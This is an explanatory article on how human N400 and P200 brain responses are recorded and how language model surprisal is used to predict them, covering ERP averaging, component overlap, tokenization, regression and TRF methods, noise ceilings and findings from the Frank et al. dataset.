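# Human N400 and P200 responses as a benchmark for language model predictions

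## What are the N400, the P200 and surprisal?

The N400 and the P200 are small changes in voltage that electrodes on the scalp detect within about half a second of a person reading or hearing a word. The N400 is a negative shift that is largest at about 400 milliseconds (ms) and shrinks when the earlier text makes the word easy to expect. The P200 is a positive shift at about 200 ms, and researchers understand much less about what causes it. Surprisal is a number from information theory that grows as a word becomes less probable given the words before it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, assign these probabilities, so researchers can calculate the surprisal of every word in a text and compare it with the brain's response to that word. Some researchers take a close match as evidence that a model's predictions resemble a person's.

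### Recording and averaging

Luck's textbook *Applied Event-Related Potential Data Analysis* explains that a metal disk on the scalp picks up voltages from the brain. The recording of these voltages over time is called the electroencephalogram, or EEG. Laboratories usually fit 32, 64 or 128 of these disks, called electrodes, with a conductive gel between the metal and the skin. Each electrode measures the difference in voltage between its location and a reference point. Electrode names follow a standard map, on which Fz, Cz and Pz are on the midline at the front, at the top and towards the back of the head.

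EEG records the voltage changes that occur in pyramidal cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, when they receive signals from other cells (Beres, 2017, *Time is of the Essence*). These changes are slower than the electrical spikes by which nerve cells fire, which are too brief for EEG to pick up. On the order of ten million cells have to act together before a signal shows at the scalp, according to *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024). EEG times brain activity to the millisecond but gives only a rough idea of where it happens.

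The response to one word is usually smaller than the background activity around it, so researchers average the responses to many words. The computer that shows the words marks the recording when each word appears. Software then cuts out the EEG around each mark, aligns these segments at word onset and averages them. ERP Info's *ERP Basics*, a set of lecture notes, explains that activity which follows every word in the same way survives the averaging, while activity with no fixed relation to the word cancels out. The resulting average is the event-related potential (ERP).

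The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of trials averaged. In an example from UC San Diego course slides, the response is 20 microvolts (millionths of a volt) and the background is 50. One trial gives a ratio of 0.4, and thirty trials give √30 × 0.4, or about 2.2. A response of 5 microvolts, nearer the size of many language effects, would need 480 trials to reach the same ratio. Averaging is also a problem for research with language models, because it removes the differences between words that word probabilities ought to explain. Michaelov and colleagues, for example, kept the single trials and used a regression to handle the noise.

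### Components and overlap

An ERP waveform is a line that rises and falls, and the obvious way to read it is to treat each bump as a separate brain process. ERP Info's *ERP Components* warns against this. A component is the contribution of some process in the brain, and researchers identify it by its polarity (positive or negative), its latency (when it occurs) and its distribution over the scalp. The names record the polarity and the rough timing, so "N400" means negative, around 400 ms. Each electrode, however, picks up all the components at once, added together:

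V(t) = w₁C₁(t) + w₂C₂(t) + w₃C₃(t) + …

Here V(t) is the voltage at one electrode at time t, each C is the time course of one component, and each w is a weight for how strongly that component reaches the electrode. The electrode records only V. In one of ERP Info's illustrations, a component peaks at 100 ms, but the first peak in the waveform comes at 50 ms because other components add to and subtract from the voltage.

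A negative component and a positive one can cancel each other when they overlap in time. Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker (2021) tested for this in *When components collide*. Their 21 participants read short stories that ended with John opening an umbrella after he had gone out in the rain, left a restaurant, or just entered a restaurant. The umbrella is implausible in the last version, and implausible words should produce a P600, a positive component that comes after the N400. The P600 appeared when the researchers compared entering the restaurant with leaving it, but not when they compared entering the restaurant with going out in the rain. "Umbrella" fits so naturally after "rain" that its N400 was small in that version. Along the midline of the head, the average voltage between 300 and 500 ms was 2.60 microvolts after "rain" and 0.03 after "entered the restaurant". The voltage after "entered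 the restaurant" stayed relatively negative for long enough to hide the later positive wave.

The same kind of overlap may have distorted much of the literature. *On the Proper Treatment of the N400 and P600 in Language Comprehension* (Brouwer and Crocker, 2017) discusses a review by Van Petten and Luka of 64 comparisons between senseless and sensible sentence endings. Of these, 21 showed both an N400 effect and a P600 effect, and 43 showed only the N400 effect. Brouwer and Crocker argue that the P600 was often there but hidden by a larger N400. They cannot prove this from the waveforms, which show only the combined response. Overlap is also a problem for a benchmark because a positive response at the same time can make a word's N400 look small.

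The "negative" in the N400's name describes the direction of the shift. The voltage may stay above zero throughout, as in the umbrella figures.

### The N400

*Reading Senseless Sentences* (Kutas and Hillyard, 1980) first reported the N400. Volunteers read 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. For eleven people, a random quarter of the sentences ended with a moderately odd word, as in "He took a sip from the waterfall." For another twelve, the odd endings were senseless, as in "He took a sip from the transmitter." Nine more people read only sensible sentences, but in a quarter of them the last word appeared in letters about three times the normal size.

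Earlier work had shown that surprising events usually produce a positive wave, the P300, some 300 to 600 ms later. The oversized words produced late positive waves, but the senseless words produced a negative wave, the N400, which began at about 250 ms and peaked at about 400 ms. The responses to senseless and ordinary endings differed by about 9 microvolts at electrode Pz, and all twelve people who had read the senseless endings showed the negative wave. Senseless endings also produced a larger N400 than endings that were merely odd.

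Kutas and Hillyard tentatively interpreted the N400 as a sign of "reprocessing" a word that had made no sense. Later work showed that nearly every word produces an N400, whether a person reads it, hears it or sees it signed, so researchers now speak of an N400 *effect* when one set of words produces a larger N400 than another. Words that make sense can also produce this effect. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* describes a 1984 experiment by Kutas and Hillyard in which "dog" produced a larger N400 than "paint" at the end of "Don't touch the wet …", because people expect "paint", even though both endings make sense.

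That experiment tied the N400 to a measure of expectation called cloze probability. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply that word when asked to fill in the missing next word of a text, so if 30 people in 100 write "paint", its cloze probability is 0.30. The N400 became steadily smaller as cloze probability rose. According to Michaelov and colleagues, such studies reported a correlation of −0.9 or stronger, which is unusually strong for a brain measure. The N400 therefore varies by degree rather than being simply present or absent.

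Cloze gives a score of zero to any word that nobody in the group supplies, whether the word is unusual but reasonable or absurd. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, give this weakness as one reason researchers turned to language models, which can assign one word a probability of one in a thousand and another one in a million.

Researchers still disagree about what mental work the N400 reflects. On the access account, it reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from long-term memory. Context lowers that effort by activating some of the meaning before the word arrives (pre-activation). On the integration account, the N400 reflects the effort of fitting the word's meaning, once retrieved, into the sentence so far. The cloze finding fits both accounts, because an expected word is normally easier both to retrieve and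 to fit in.

A second result from the 1984 work bears more directly on the dispute. Most people expect the sentence "He liked lemon and sugar in his …" to end with "tea". "Coffee" and "dog" are both poor endings, but "coffee" draws a smaller N400. The access account explains this well, because if the context has activated much of the meaning of "tea", part of the meaning of "coffee" is active too. A defender of integration could reply that coffee with lemon is at least easier to imagine than dog with lemon. This reply is weakened somewhat by later studies, noted by Michaelov and colleagues, that found the same reduction for related words that made no sense in their sentences. Delogu and colleagues favor the access account and attribute integration to the P600. Other researchers think the N400 reflects both, and *Co-registration of eye movements and neuroimaging for studying contextual predictions*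 reports that the field has reached no consensus. The dispute matters for comparisons with language models because an N400 that reflects access measures roughly how far the context had prepared the reader for a word, which is close to what a model's probability expresses. The link to probability is less direct if the N400 reflects integration.

### The P200 and the P600

The P200, or P2, is a positive-going component that occurs about 200 ms after a stimulus appears. Beres groups it with the early components that almost any visible stimulus produces and that researchers generally link to basic perception. Consistent with this, Kutas and Hillyard found a positive peak at 209 ms in response to oversized words. Delogu and colleagues describe the P200's role in sentences as "still poorly understood", and researchers disagree about whether it responds to a word's predictability.

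The P600 is a positive-going component that starts about 500 to 600 ms after a word. Researchers first linked it to grammatical problems, as in "All turtles have four leg", and later to difficulty in making sense of a word in context more generally. Krieger and colleagues propose that it may be a better index of surprisal than the N400.

### From probability to surprisal

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The simplest kind, an n-gram model, gets them by counting. In an example from *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026), the probability of "sugar" after "cream and" is the number of times "cream and sugar" occurs in a large collection of text, divided by the number of times "cream and" occurs. Counting works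 poorly for sequences that the collection doesn't contain. If "feed my iguana" never occurs in it, "iguana" gets a probability of zero, or close to zero, even if "feed my snake" does occur.

Neural language models, including the GPT family, get round this by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. What the model learns about feeding snakes then carries over to iguanas. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the next word throughout a very large amount of text, and small adjustments to its internal weights after each error move these probabilities closer to those of the language in the text.

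Surprisal turns such a probability into a measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

The vertical bar means "given", and surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose a model gives "paint" a probability of 0.30 after "Don't touch the wet", and "dog" a probability of 0.003. The surprisal of "paint" is −log₂ 0.30, or 1.7 bits, and that of "dog" is −log₂ 0.003, or 8.4 bits. A word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

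The logarithm matters most among unlikely words. A fall in probability from 0.30 to 0.003 adds 6.6 bits, and a further fall from 0.003 to 0.00003 adds another 6.6, although the second fall is less than 0.003 in absolute terms. Surprisal also depends only on the probability of the word that appeared. "Dog" has a surprisal of 8.4 bits whether the rest of the probability was concentrated on one word or spread over thousands. The N400 seems to behave similarly. Readers strongly expect "The bill was due at the end of the" to finish with "month". According to Michaelov and colleagues, finishing it with "hour" produces an N400 similar in size to that of an unlikely word in a sentence with no strongly expected ending.

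Surprisal theory, which John Hale introduced in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. In the example above, "dog" should take a reader nearly five times as much effort as "paint". The theory is about processing effort in general, so using it to predict the N400 requires assuming that the size of the N400 reflects that effort. The theory also refers to the reader's own expectations, which draw on grammar, word patterns and knowledge of the world. A model's surprisal is an estimate based on the model's expectations instead, and it may be a poor one.

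Krieger and colleagues point out that, under surprisal theory, everything a system knows about language affects processing effort through one number per word, which Levy called a "causal bottleneck". Hale computed surprisal with a grammar-based parser, and later researchers used n-gram counts and then neural networks. If two such systems give a word the same probability, the theory predicts the same effort for it, however they computed that probability.

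Researchers can test whether a language model's probabilities predict the size of the N400 or the P200 by comparing the probabilities with recordings. Whether a model that passes this test is human-like, meaning that it reaches its predictions in something like the way people do, is a separate question. Copeland and Payne (2026), in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, distinguish predictability, which is a property of a text, from prediction, which happens in a reader's mind. A language model could measure the predictability of a text very accurately and still have little in common with the reader.

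## How are brain responses predicted from a language model?

Researchers give a person and a language model the same text, then calculate how well a number from the model predicts the voltage recorded from the person after each word. They do this with regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of some numbers that best predicts another. A regression that predicts a brain response from features of the text or sound is called an encoding model. Several of the many choices researchers make in this procedure affect how well the language model appears to predict the voltage.

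### One voltage and one surprisal for each word

In a typical reading study, words appear one at a time in the middle of a screen, which keeps the reader's eyes still. Frank and colleagues published a widely used dataset in 2015 in which 24 people read 205 sentences, a total of 1,931 words. If every response were usable, the dataset would contain 46,344 responses, one per reader for each word. *Bayesian Modeling of Language-Evoked Event-Related Potentials* (Turco and Houghton, 2022) reanalyzed this dataset.

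Software first removes the traces of blinks, heartbeats and muscle movements from the EEG, then cuts out the stretch around each word. Alkhoury, O'Sullivan and colleagues, in *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG* (2025), looked for signs of understanding in two adolescents with severe brain injuries. For a test with sensible and senseless sentences, they kept the EEG from 200 ms before the critical word to 800 ms after it. They then subtracted the average voltage of the 200 ms before the word, so that slow drifts in the recording would not count as a response to it. Researchers commonly measure the N400 by averaging the remaining voltage between 300 and 500 ms after the word, which gives one number per word, person and electrode.

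Krieger and colleagues gave each language model the text before the target word, took the word's probability from the model's output and converted it to surprisal. They used only models that process text from left to right, because a reader hasn't yet seen the words that follow. Their models had a maximum input length of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, so a longer story has to be split into overlapping windows.

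Researchers also include each word's frequency in ordinary language, length and position in the sentence as controls in the regression. Surprising words tend to be rare and long, and the brain responds to rarity and length whether or not it is predicting anything. Adding these controls can therefore reduce the apparent effect of surprisal. If frequency has a curved effect but the regression allows only a straight line, part of the frequency effect may still be attributed to surprisal. For this reason, Smith and Kutas (2015), in *Regression-based estimation of ERP waveforms*, prefer controls that are slightly too flexible to ones that are slightly too rigid.

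### Words in pieces

Most language models don't predict whole words. Their vocabularies consist of tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, and a rarer word such as "matron" may consist of the tokens "mat" and "ron". The probability of the whole word is the probability of "mat" times the probability of "ron" after "mat". Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

surprisal(matron) = surprisal(mat) + surprisal(ron, given mat)

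Summing the pieces this way is standard practice, but *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) showed that it can give wrong word probabilities. In most vocabularies, the token that starts a word includes the space before it, and nothing marks the end of the word. The probability of "mat" therefore includes the probability of every longer word that begins with the same token. In "I was a ___ in France", "matron" makes far more sense than "mat", but the standard method can never give it a higher probability. The probabilities of all possible words can also add up to more than 1.

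The error can be several bits, as in this invented example. After "I was a", a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.02. After "mat", it gives "ron" a probability of 0.90 and the start of a new word 0.05. The standard method then gives "mat" a surprisal of 5.6 bits and "matron" 5.8. It adds the 4.3 bits for the unlikely space after "mat" to the ordinary next word, "in". Oh and Schuler's correction assigns the space to the word before it, which gives "mat" about 10 bits. This is also closer to reading, since a reader can see the space and knows that the word has ended.

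Oh and Schuler tested the correction on reading times, not EEG, and found that it made surprisal fit the data worse. Pimentel and Meister proposed the same correction at about the same time and found small improvements on the same two collections of reading times. Oh and Schuler suspect the results differ because the two teams used different regressions. Krieger and colleagues expect token effects to be minor, which seems reasonable except for words next to an unlikely space, for example where the model strongly expects a comma.

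The way a tokenizer splits words can also distort surprisal estimates. In an example from *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023), the tokenizer split "tulip" so that "bulbs" came directly after "lip". An n-gram model, which uses only the last few tokens, gave "bulbs" a much higher surprisal than it did when the pieces were meaningful units. Models like GPT-2 are less prone to this because they also use the earlier part of "tulip" and everything before it.

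Researchers disagree about whether tokens matter to the theory. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) argues that they don't, because one can in principle calculate the probability of any string of characters by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. It treats doing this in practice as an engineering problem. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that choosing between characters, sub-words and words is a claim about what readers predict. This objection is strongest against researchers who pick whichever unit best fits the data and then present the result as a test of the same theory.

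### Mixed-effects regression on a time window

The most common analysis takes the average voltage in the N400 window and predicts it with a mixed-effects regression:

V = β₀ + β₁ · surprisal + β₂ · frequency + β₃ · position + u(person) + u(item) + u(electrode) + ε

V is the voltage for one word, one person and one electrode. The β terms are weights that apply to everyone. The weight of interest is β₁, which should be negative because more surprising words make the N400 more negative. The u terms, called random intercepts, let each person, test item and electrode have a higher or lower voltage overall. Without them, the regression would treat, say, 26 electrodes on one head as 26 independent pieces of evidence. ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

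Krieger and colleagues used this form, with 300–500 ms as the window for the N400 and 600–1,000 ms for the P600. A fuller version adds random slopes, which let the effect of surprisal vary between people. Omitting these slopes can make an effect look more certain than it is, but researchers have to simplify if the software can't find a stable solution, which can happen when there are many slopes. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), a study of brain scans that track blood oxygen (fMRI), started with every random effect and removed one at a time until the fitting worked.

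Turco and Houghton used a related Bayesian regression, which lets the effect of surprisal vary by person, type of word and ERP component. It pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so one noisy recording distorts the results less. Their average N400 coefficients were small and similar to those Frank and colleagues had reported, −0.17 with surprisal from an n-gram model and −0.22 with surprisal from a recurrent neural network. Turco and Houghton standardized surprisal, so each of their coefficients is the change in response for an increase of one standard deviation in surprisal.

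### A regression at every time point

Averaging over a window discards the course of the response within it, and it assumes that the researcher chose the right window. The alternative is to fit a separate regression at every electrode and every moment:

Vᵢ(t) = β₀(t) + β₁(t) · surprisalᵢ + εᵢ(t)

Here i is the word and t is the time since it appeared. Without surprisal, the best value of β₀(t) is the average voltage at time t, as Urbach and Portnoy point out in *fitgrid* (2021). The ordinary ERP is therefore the simplest case of this regression. With surprisal included, β₁(t) forms a second waveform that shows how much one more unit of surprisal changes the voltage at each moment. Smith and Kutas call such waveforms regression-based ERPs, or rERPs.

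This takes a great many regressions. *Referential Chains Reveal Predictive Processes and Form-to-Function Mapping* gives the count for one second of EEG at 500 samples per second, which is 500 regressions per electrode. With 26 electrodes that makes 13,000 for each person. Some would give a significant result by chance, so Krieger and colleagues adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. Another version, in *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*, replaces the separate regressions for each person with one mixed-effects regression per electrode and time point:

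Y = β₀ + S₀ + I₀ + (β₁ + S₁ + I₁) · X + ε

S₀ and I₀ are the random intercepts for subjects and items, S₁ and I₁ are the random slopes, and X is a predictor such as surprisal.

The fitted regressions can also show whether surprisal predicts the differences between types of sentence. Krieger and colleagues took experiments with three or four sentence types and fitted rERPs with surprisal as the only predictor, leaving out sentence type. They then calculated the predicted voltage for every trial, averaged the predictions for each sentence type, and compared the resulting waveforms with the real ones. Surprisal can be a statistically significant predictor overall and still predict the wrong order of voltages across sentence types, which a single score for the whole dataset would not show.

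Regressions of this kind can also help separate overlapping components. For the experiments where a large N400 obscured a later P600, Krieger and colleagues fitted a regression with ratings of each target word's plausibility and of its association with the context. They then recalculated the voltages with association set to its average for every trial. In these recalculated voltages, implausible words showed the larger P600 that had been hidden in the raw waveforms.

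Both the window regression and the rERP assume that voltage changes linearly with surprisal. Smith and Kutas consider this a fair approximation in many cases, but the assumption fails when a predictor changes the timing of a response as well as its size. In their button-press task, voltage between 400 and 600 ms was more positive on trials with medium response times than on fast or slow trials, because the peak came at different moments. A straight line fitted to voltage against response time therefore has a slope of nearly zero. Curved functions called splines can capture the pattern, but they need more data.

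### Temporal response functions for continuous speech

People speak about one word every 300 to 500 ms, and the brain's response to each word can last a second or more, so the N400 to one word overlaps with the early response to the next. Simple averaging can't separate the two. Because the frequencies of neighboring words are correlated in ordinary English, averaging can also make a late response to one word look like an early response to the next.

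The solution is to stop cutting the EEG into segments and fit one regression to the whole recording. Researchers who study speech call the resulting set of weights a temporal response function, or TRF. *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026), which deals with listening in noise, gives the equation as

r(t) = Σₖ Σ_τ sₖ(t − τ) · wₖ(τ) + ε(t)

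r(t) is the EEG at time t, and each sₖ is one feature of the speech, such as surprisal. wₖ(τ) is the weight of feature sₖ at a delay of τ between the feature and the brain's response. The surprisal feature equals each word's surprisal at the start of that word and is zero everywhere else.

For example, suppose a word with a surprisal of 8 bits starts at 0 ms and a word with a surprisal of 2 bits starts at 300 ms. Suppose also that the weights are −0.25 µV per bit at a delay of 400 ms and +0.10 µV per bit at a delay of 100 ms (both invented). The EEG at 400 ms should then be 8 × (−0.25) + 2 × 0.10 = −1.8 µV. One such equation isn't enough to separate the two words' contributions, but thousands are, because the spacing and surprisals of the words vary.

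Smith and Kutas checked this with simulated recordings, where they knew the true response. In one simulation, events came every 200 to 400 ms, so that nearly four responses overlapped at any moment. In another, they came exactly every 300 ms, and the property that shaped each response was strongly correlated (0.9) from one event to the next. With about ten minutes of data, ordinary analysis gave completely wrong waveforms, but the overlap correction recovered the right ones. When words come at a fixed pace, the average response to a word cannot be separated from the response to the word before, but the effect of surprisal can still be estimated. This is useful for reading experiments, which often present words at a fixed rate.

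Dou, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic modeling of EEG responses to natural speech reveals earlier processing*, applied the method to 19 people who each listened to about an hour of an audiobook. They took surprisal from GPT-2 and included two controls, a series of identical impulses marking where each word began and the loudness of the speech over time. The TRF for surprisal had a clear dip at a delay of about 400 ms that looked much like a classic N400.

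An ordinary TRF gives every word a response of the same shape and timing, so surprisal can change only the response's size. Dou and colleagues also let surprisal shift and stretch the response. They found that predictable words had earlier and smaller peaks, and their more flexible model predicted new EEG more accurately. TRFs also assume that overlapping responses add up. Smith and Kutas say that the brain "surely" violates this assumption, and they suggest using the method to find out where. They cite an experiment with images shown twelve times a second, in which correcting for overlap explained more of the EEG than averaging did.

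A TRF also needs plenty of data, because it has one weight for every feature at every delay. One of the TRFs in *The effects of data quantity on performance of temporal response function analyses* had three features and 232 delays, or 696 weights per electrode. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (Crosse, Zuk and colleagues, 2021) recommends at least 10 to 20 minutes of recording per condition, and more for features that occur only now and then, such as word onsets.

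### From one number to hundreds

Surprisal gives the regression one number per word. The alternative is to predict the brain response from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model that represents the word in its context. These lists contained 768, 1,280 and 5,120 numbers in the three models that Krieger and colleagues used. A hidden-state regression gives each number its own weight:

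V = β₀ + β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + … + β₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + ε

The Frank dataset has 1,931 words, so an ordinary regression with 5,120 weights could fit every word's average voltage exactly, including the noise, and then poorly predict the voltages for words in new sentences.

Regularization reduces the problem by penalizing large weights. The usual form, ridge regression, has the solution

w = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹Sᵀr

The matrix S holds the features, r holds the recorded responses, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero. Researchers often reduce the number of features first. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), an fMRI study, compressed each hidden state to 100 numbers before applying ridge regression.

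Regularization only limits overfitting, so the regression also has to be tested on data that were not used to fit it. Crosse and colleagues advise using 70 to 90% of the recording to find the weights, some of the rest to choose λ, and a final part, untouched until the end, for the test. In cross-validation, each part of the recording is held out in turn. For example, *Dissociable electrophysiological measures of natural language processing reveal differences in speech comprehension* trained a TRF on three quarters of the trials and predicted the remaining quarter, repeating this for each quarter. The parts should be continuous stretches of the recording. EEG samples a few milliseconds apart are nearly the same, so if single samples were assigned at random, the test data would contain near copies of the training data.

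Surprisal and hidden states support different conclusions when used as predictors. With surprisal, the regression can do little more than scale one series of precomputed numbers, so a good fit is evidence about surprisal itself. A hidden state also contains information about a word's length, its grammatical role and the topic of the text, and the regression can use whichever of these helps. A good fit then shows only that the model contains useful information somewhere, which is much weaker evidence about prediction.

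### Scoring the fit

The usual way to score surprisal in a mixed-effects regression is to fit the regression twice, with and without it. Each version has a likelihood L, which measures how probable the recorded voltages are according to the fitted regression. Akaike's Information Criterion (AIC) combines the likelihood with a penalty for the number of weights k:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Lower AIC values are better. The likelihood-ratio test doubles the gain in ln L to get a statistic called χ² (chi-squared), then compares it with the chi-squared distribution, which describes the values a useless predictor would produce by chance. If including surprisal adds one weight, the AIC falls by χ² − 2. In one of the experiments that Krieger and colleagues examined, every target word had appeared earlier in the text, and the sentence types produced no N400 differences. Surprisal from the smallest language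 model gave a χ² of 0.17 there (p = 0.68), so by this formula adding it would raise the AIC by 1.83.

The likelihood-ratio test works only when one regression contains all the predictors of the other. The AIC doesn't have this restriction, so researchers can use it to compare surprisal from two language models. AIC values can't be compared across datasets, though, because they grow with the amount of data. If surprisal explained 1% of the variation in 46,344 independent responses, the AIC would improve by about 464. The same effect in a tenth of the data would improve it by about 45. A large AIC difference is therefore strong evidence of an effect, but the effect may be tiny.

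These tests assume that the regression describes the noise correctly, which is hard to ensure with continuous EEG because each sample resembles the one before. A permutation test avoids this problem by using shuffled data to estimate how well the model would predict by chance. Alkhoury and colleagues, who also played their two patients an audiobook, kept the start time of every word but shuffled the surprisal values among the words. They did this 1,000 times, each time fitting a new TRF and measuring how well it predicted unseen EEG. The p-value was the share of shuffled versions that predicted better than the real one, and it was below 0.02 for both patients. Shuffling also separates the surprisal values from the words' other properties, such as frequency. A significant result shows that the surprisal values carried some information about the responses, but that information may have come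 from a property correlated with surprisal.

### The noise ceiling

A brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on unseen data. For EEG these correlations are usually low, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that each bit of surprisal makes the N400 more negative by 0.25 µV, that the surprisals of the words in a text have a standard deviation of 4 bits, and that nothing else about the words matters. The part of the response that surprisal can predict then has a standard deviation of 0.25 × 4, or 1 µV. Suppose also that the background activity in a single trial has a standard deviation of 10 µV. A predictor with no errors at all would reach a correlation of

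r = signal / √(signal² + noise²) = 1 / √(1 + 100) ≈ 0.10

If researchers average the response to each word over 20 people, the noise falls to 10/√20, or about 2.2 µV, and the best possible correlation rises to 1/√(1 + 5), or about 0.41, even though the language model and the brains are the same. The real signal may well be smaller. Coefficients like those from the Frank dataset suggest a change of about 0.2 µV per standard deviation of surprisal. With 10 µV of noise, surprisal could then reach a correlation of only about 0.02 on single trials.

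The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach. A raw correlation of 0.08 would be 80% of the ceiling in the single-trial example but 20% after averaging over 20 people, so the raw correlation means little by itself. Researchers often report a normalized score, the raw correlation divided by the ceiling.

With real data, the ceiling has to be estimated. In *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025), an EEG study of responses to pictures, each test picture appeared 80 times. The researchers split the 80 responses into two random halves and averaged each half. The correlation between the two halves gave a lower bound for the ceiling, and the correlation between one half and the average of all 80 gave an upper bound. They repeated the split 100 times and averaged the results. The lower bound is too low because it uses a noisy average in place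 of the perfect predictor, and the upper bound is too high because the full average includes the same noise as the half it is compared with. The gap between the bounds can be wide when data are noisy. In the invented N400 example, with the 20 people split into two groups of ten, the bounds would be 0.09 and 0.74, and the true ceiling for a group of ten would be 0.30.

Repeating a sentence changes the N400, so language researchers tend to estimate the noise ceiling from the agreement between people rather than from repeated readings by one person. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), an fMRI study in which no participant saw the same item twice, compared different participants' responses to the same item. This method counts every real difference between people as noise. A regression with separate weights for each person can capture some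 of those differences, so its normalized score may be too high, or even above 1.

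## How closely does model surprisal track the N400?

Surprisal reliably predicts the size of the N400, but in ordinary sentences the effect is small. Much of the later work starts from *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words* (Frank, Otten and colleagues, 2015), the source of the widely used dataset of 24 readers and 205 English sentences.

### The N400 in ordinary sentences

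Frank and colleagues took their sentences from three little-known novels because they wanted sentences that nobody had written for an experiment. None contained grammatical errors or nonsense. Each word stayed on the screen for 190 ms plus 20 ms per character, followed by a blank screen for 390 ms, so a new word appeared about every 700 ms. After just over half of the sentences, readers answered a yes-or-no question that checked whether they were paying attention.

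The surprisal values came from three types of language model, all tiny by today's standards. The n-gram models used only the previous one to three words. The recurrent neural networks used a running summary of the whole sentence so far. The phrase-structure grammars calculated each word's probability from the probabilities of the sentence's possible grammatical structures, such as a noun phrase inside a verb phrase. All three types learned from up to 1.06 million sentences of written British English, and three extra n-gram models learned from 4.8 million sentences.

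The researchers also calculated entropy reduction, which is how much a word reduces the uncertainty about the rest of the sentence. If four continuations are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A word that leaves only one of them possible removes all 2 bits, though its surprisal may be higher or lower than 2 bits. They calculated both surprisal and entropy reduction for words and for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), which made four measures in all.

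They compared these measures with six ERP components: the N400, the P600, two negative components at the left front of the head that some researchers link to grammar, and two positive components that follow the N400. They did not include the P200.

Four measures and six components give 24 pairings, some of which would look significant by chance. Frank and colleagues therefore searched for promising pairings in the odd-numbered readers and tested them in the even-numbered ones. A pairing qualified if at least one model's values improved the regression fit with a χ² above 3.84, the effect went in the expected direction, and more accurate language models produced a stronger effect. Four pairings qualified, but only the one between word surprisal and the N400 was also significant in the twelve even-numbered readers, where all three types of model reached a χ² above 11 (p < 0.001).

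The N400 grew by only about 0.2 µV for each increase of one standard deviation in surprisal, and by about 1 µV across the full range of surprisal. Experiments that vary only the last word of hand-written sentences typically find a difference of about 4 µV between expected and unexpected endings. Frank and colleagues suggest that the last word of a sentence produces larger effects, or that hand-written sentences contain sharper contrasts in predictability than novels do. Either way, the N400 is easier to predict in a controlled experiment than throughout a story.

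The effect also came mostly, and perhaps only, from content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Function words such as "the" and "of" made up 47% of the data and showed no reliable effect, possibly because their surprisal didn't vary much in these sentences.

Frank and colleagues argue that something other than surprisal is very unlikely to have produced the result, because it would also have to explain why the language models that predicted English text better almost always predicted the N400 better. This argument works well against properties like word length, which are the same for every model, but less well against semantic association, because a better language model probably captures more of that too.

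They also concluded that readers don't use the hierarchical structure of a sentence to form expectations, because the grammars' surprisal didn't reliably explain anything beyond what the other two types of model explained. This is weak evidence, because they tested only one kind of grammar, and it may have done badly because it estimated probabilities poorly.

de Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023), in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*, reanalyzed the same recordings with surprisal from seven transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and today's chatbots. Surprisal from all seven predicted both the N400 and the P600, while surprisal from the older models still predicted only the N400. The original study found no P600 effect partly because its language models were too weak.

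### Probability or its logarithm?

Frank and colleagues used surprisal, which is logarithmic in a word's probability, but some theories predict that the N400 changes linearly with probability. On the "proportional pre-activation" account, the context activates each possible word in proportion to its probability, and the N400 reflects the activation still missing when the word appears, which is 1 − P(word).

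A logarithm follows if the reader instead holds a probability for every possible next word and has to revise all of them when the actual word arrives. Information theory measures the size of such a revision by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is the probability of each word before the revision and q its probability afterwards:

D = Σ q(w) · log₂ [q(w) / p(w)]

Once the reader has seen the word, q is 1 for that word and 0 for all others, so the only term left in the sum is log₂ [1 / p(word)], which is the word's surprisal.

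The linear and logarithmic accounts differ most for unlikely words. Szewczyk and Federmeier (2021), in *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, give the example of two words with log-probabilities of −10 and −20. Their probabilities differ by only 0.00005, so the linear account predicts practically the same N400 for both. The logarithmic account predicts an N400 difference as large as that between the first word and a word that was certain to appear. Cloze tests can't distinguish the accounts here, because nobody supplies either word.

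Szewczyk and Federmeier took probabilities from the largest version of GPT-2 (about 1.5 billion parameters) and reanalyzed five experiments with 138 participants. In the first experiment, 32 people read sentences that ended either with the most expected word or with a plausible word that people rarely supplied. The average cloze probability was 0.54 for expected endings and 0.005 for unexpected ones. The researchers added a period after each final word to mark the end of the sentence, and corrected the probabilities of words like "crow" that are also the first piece of a longer word ("crowbar").

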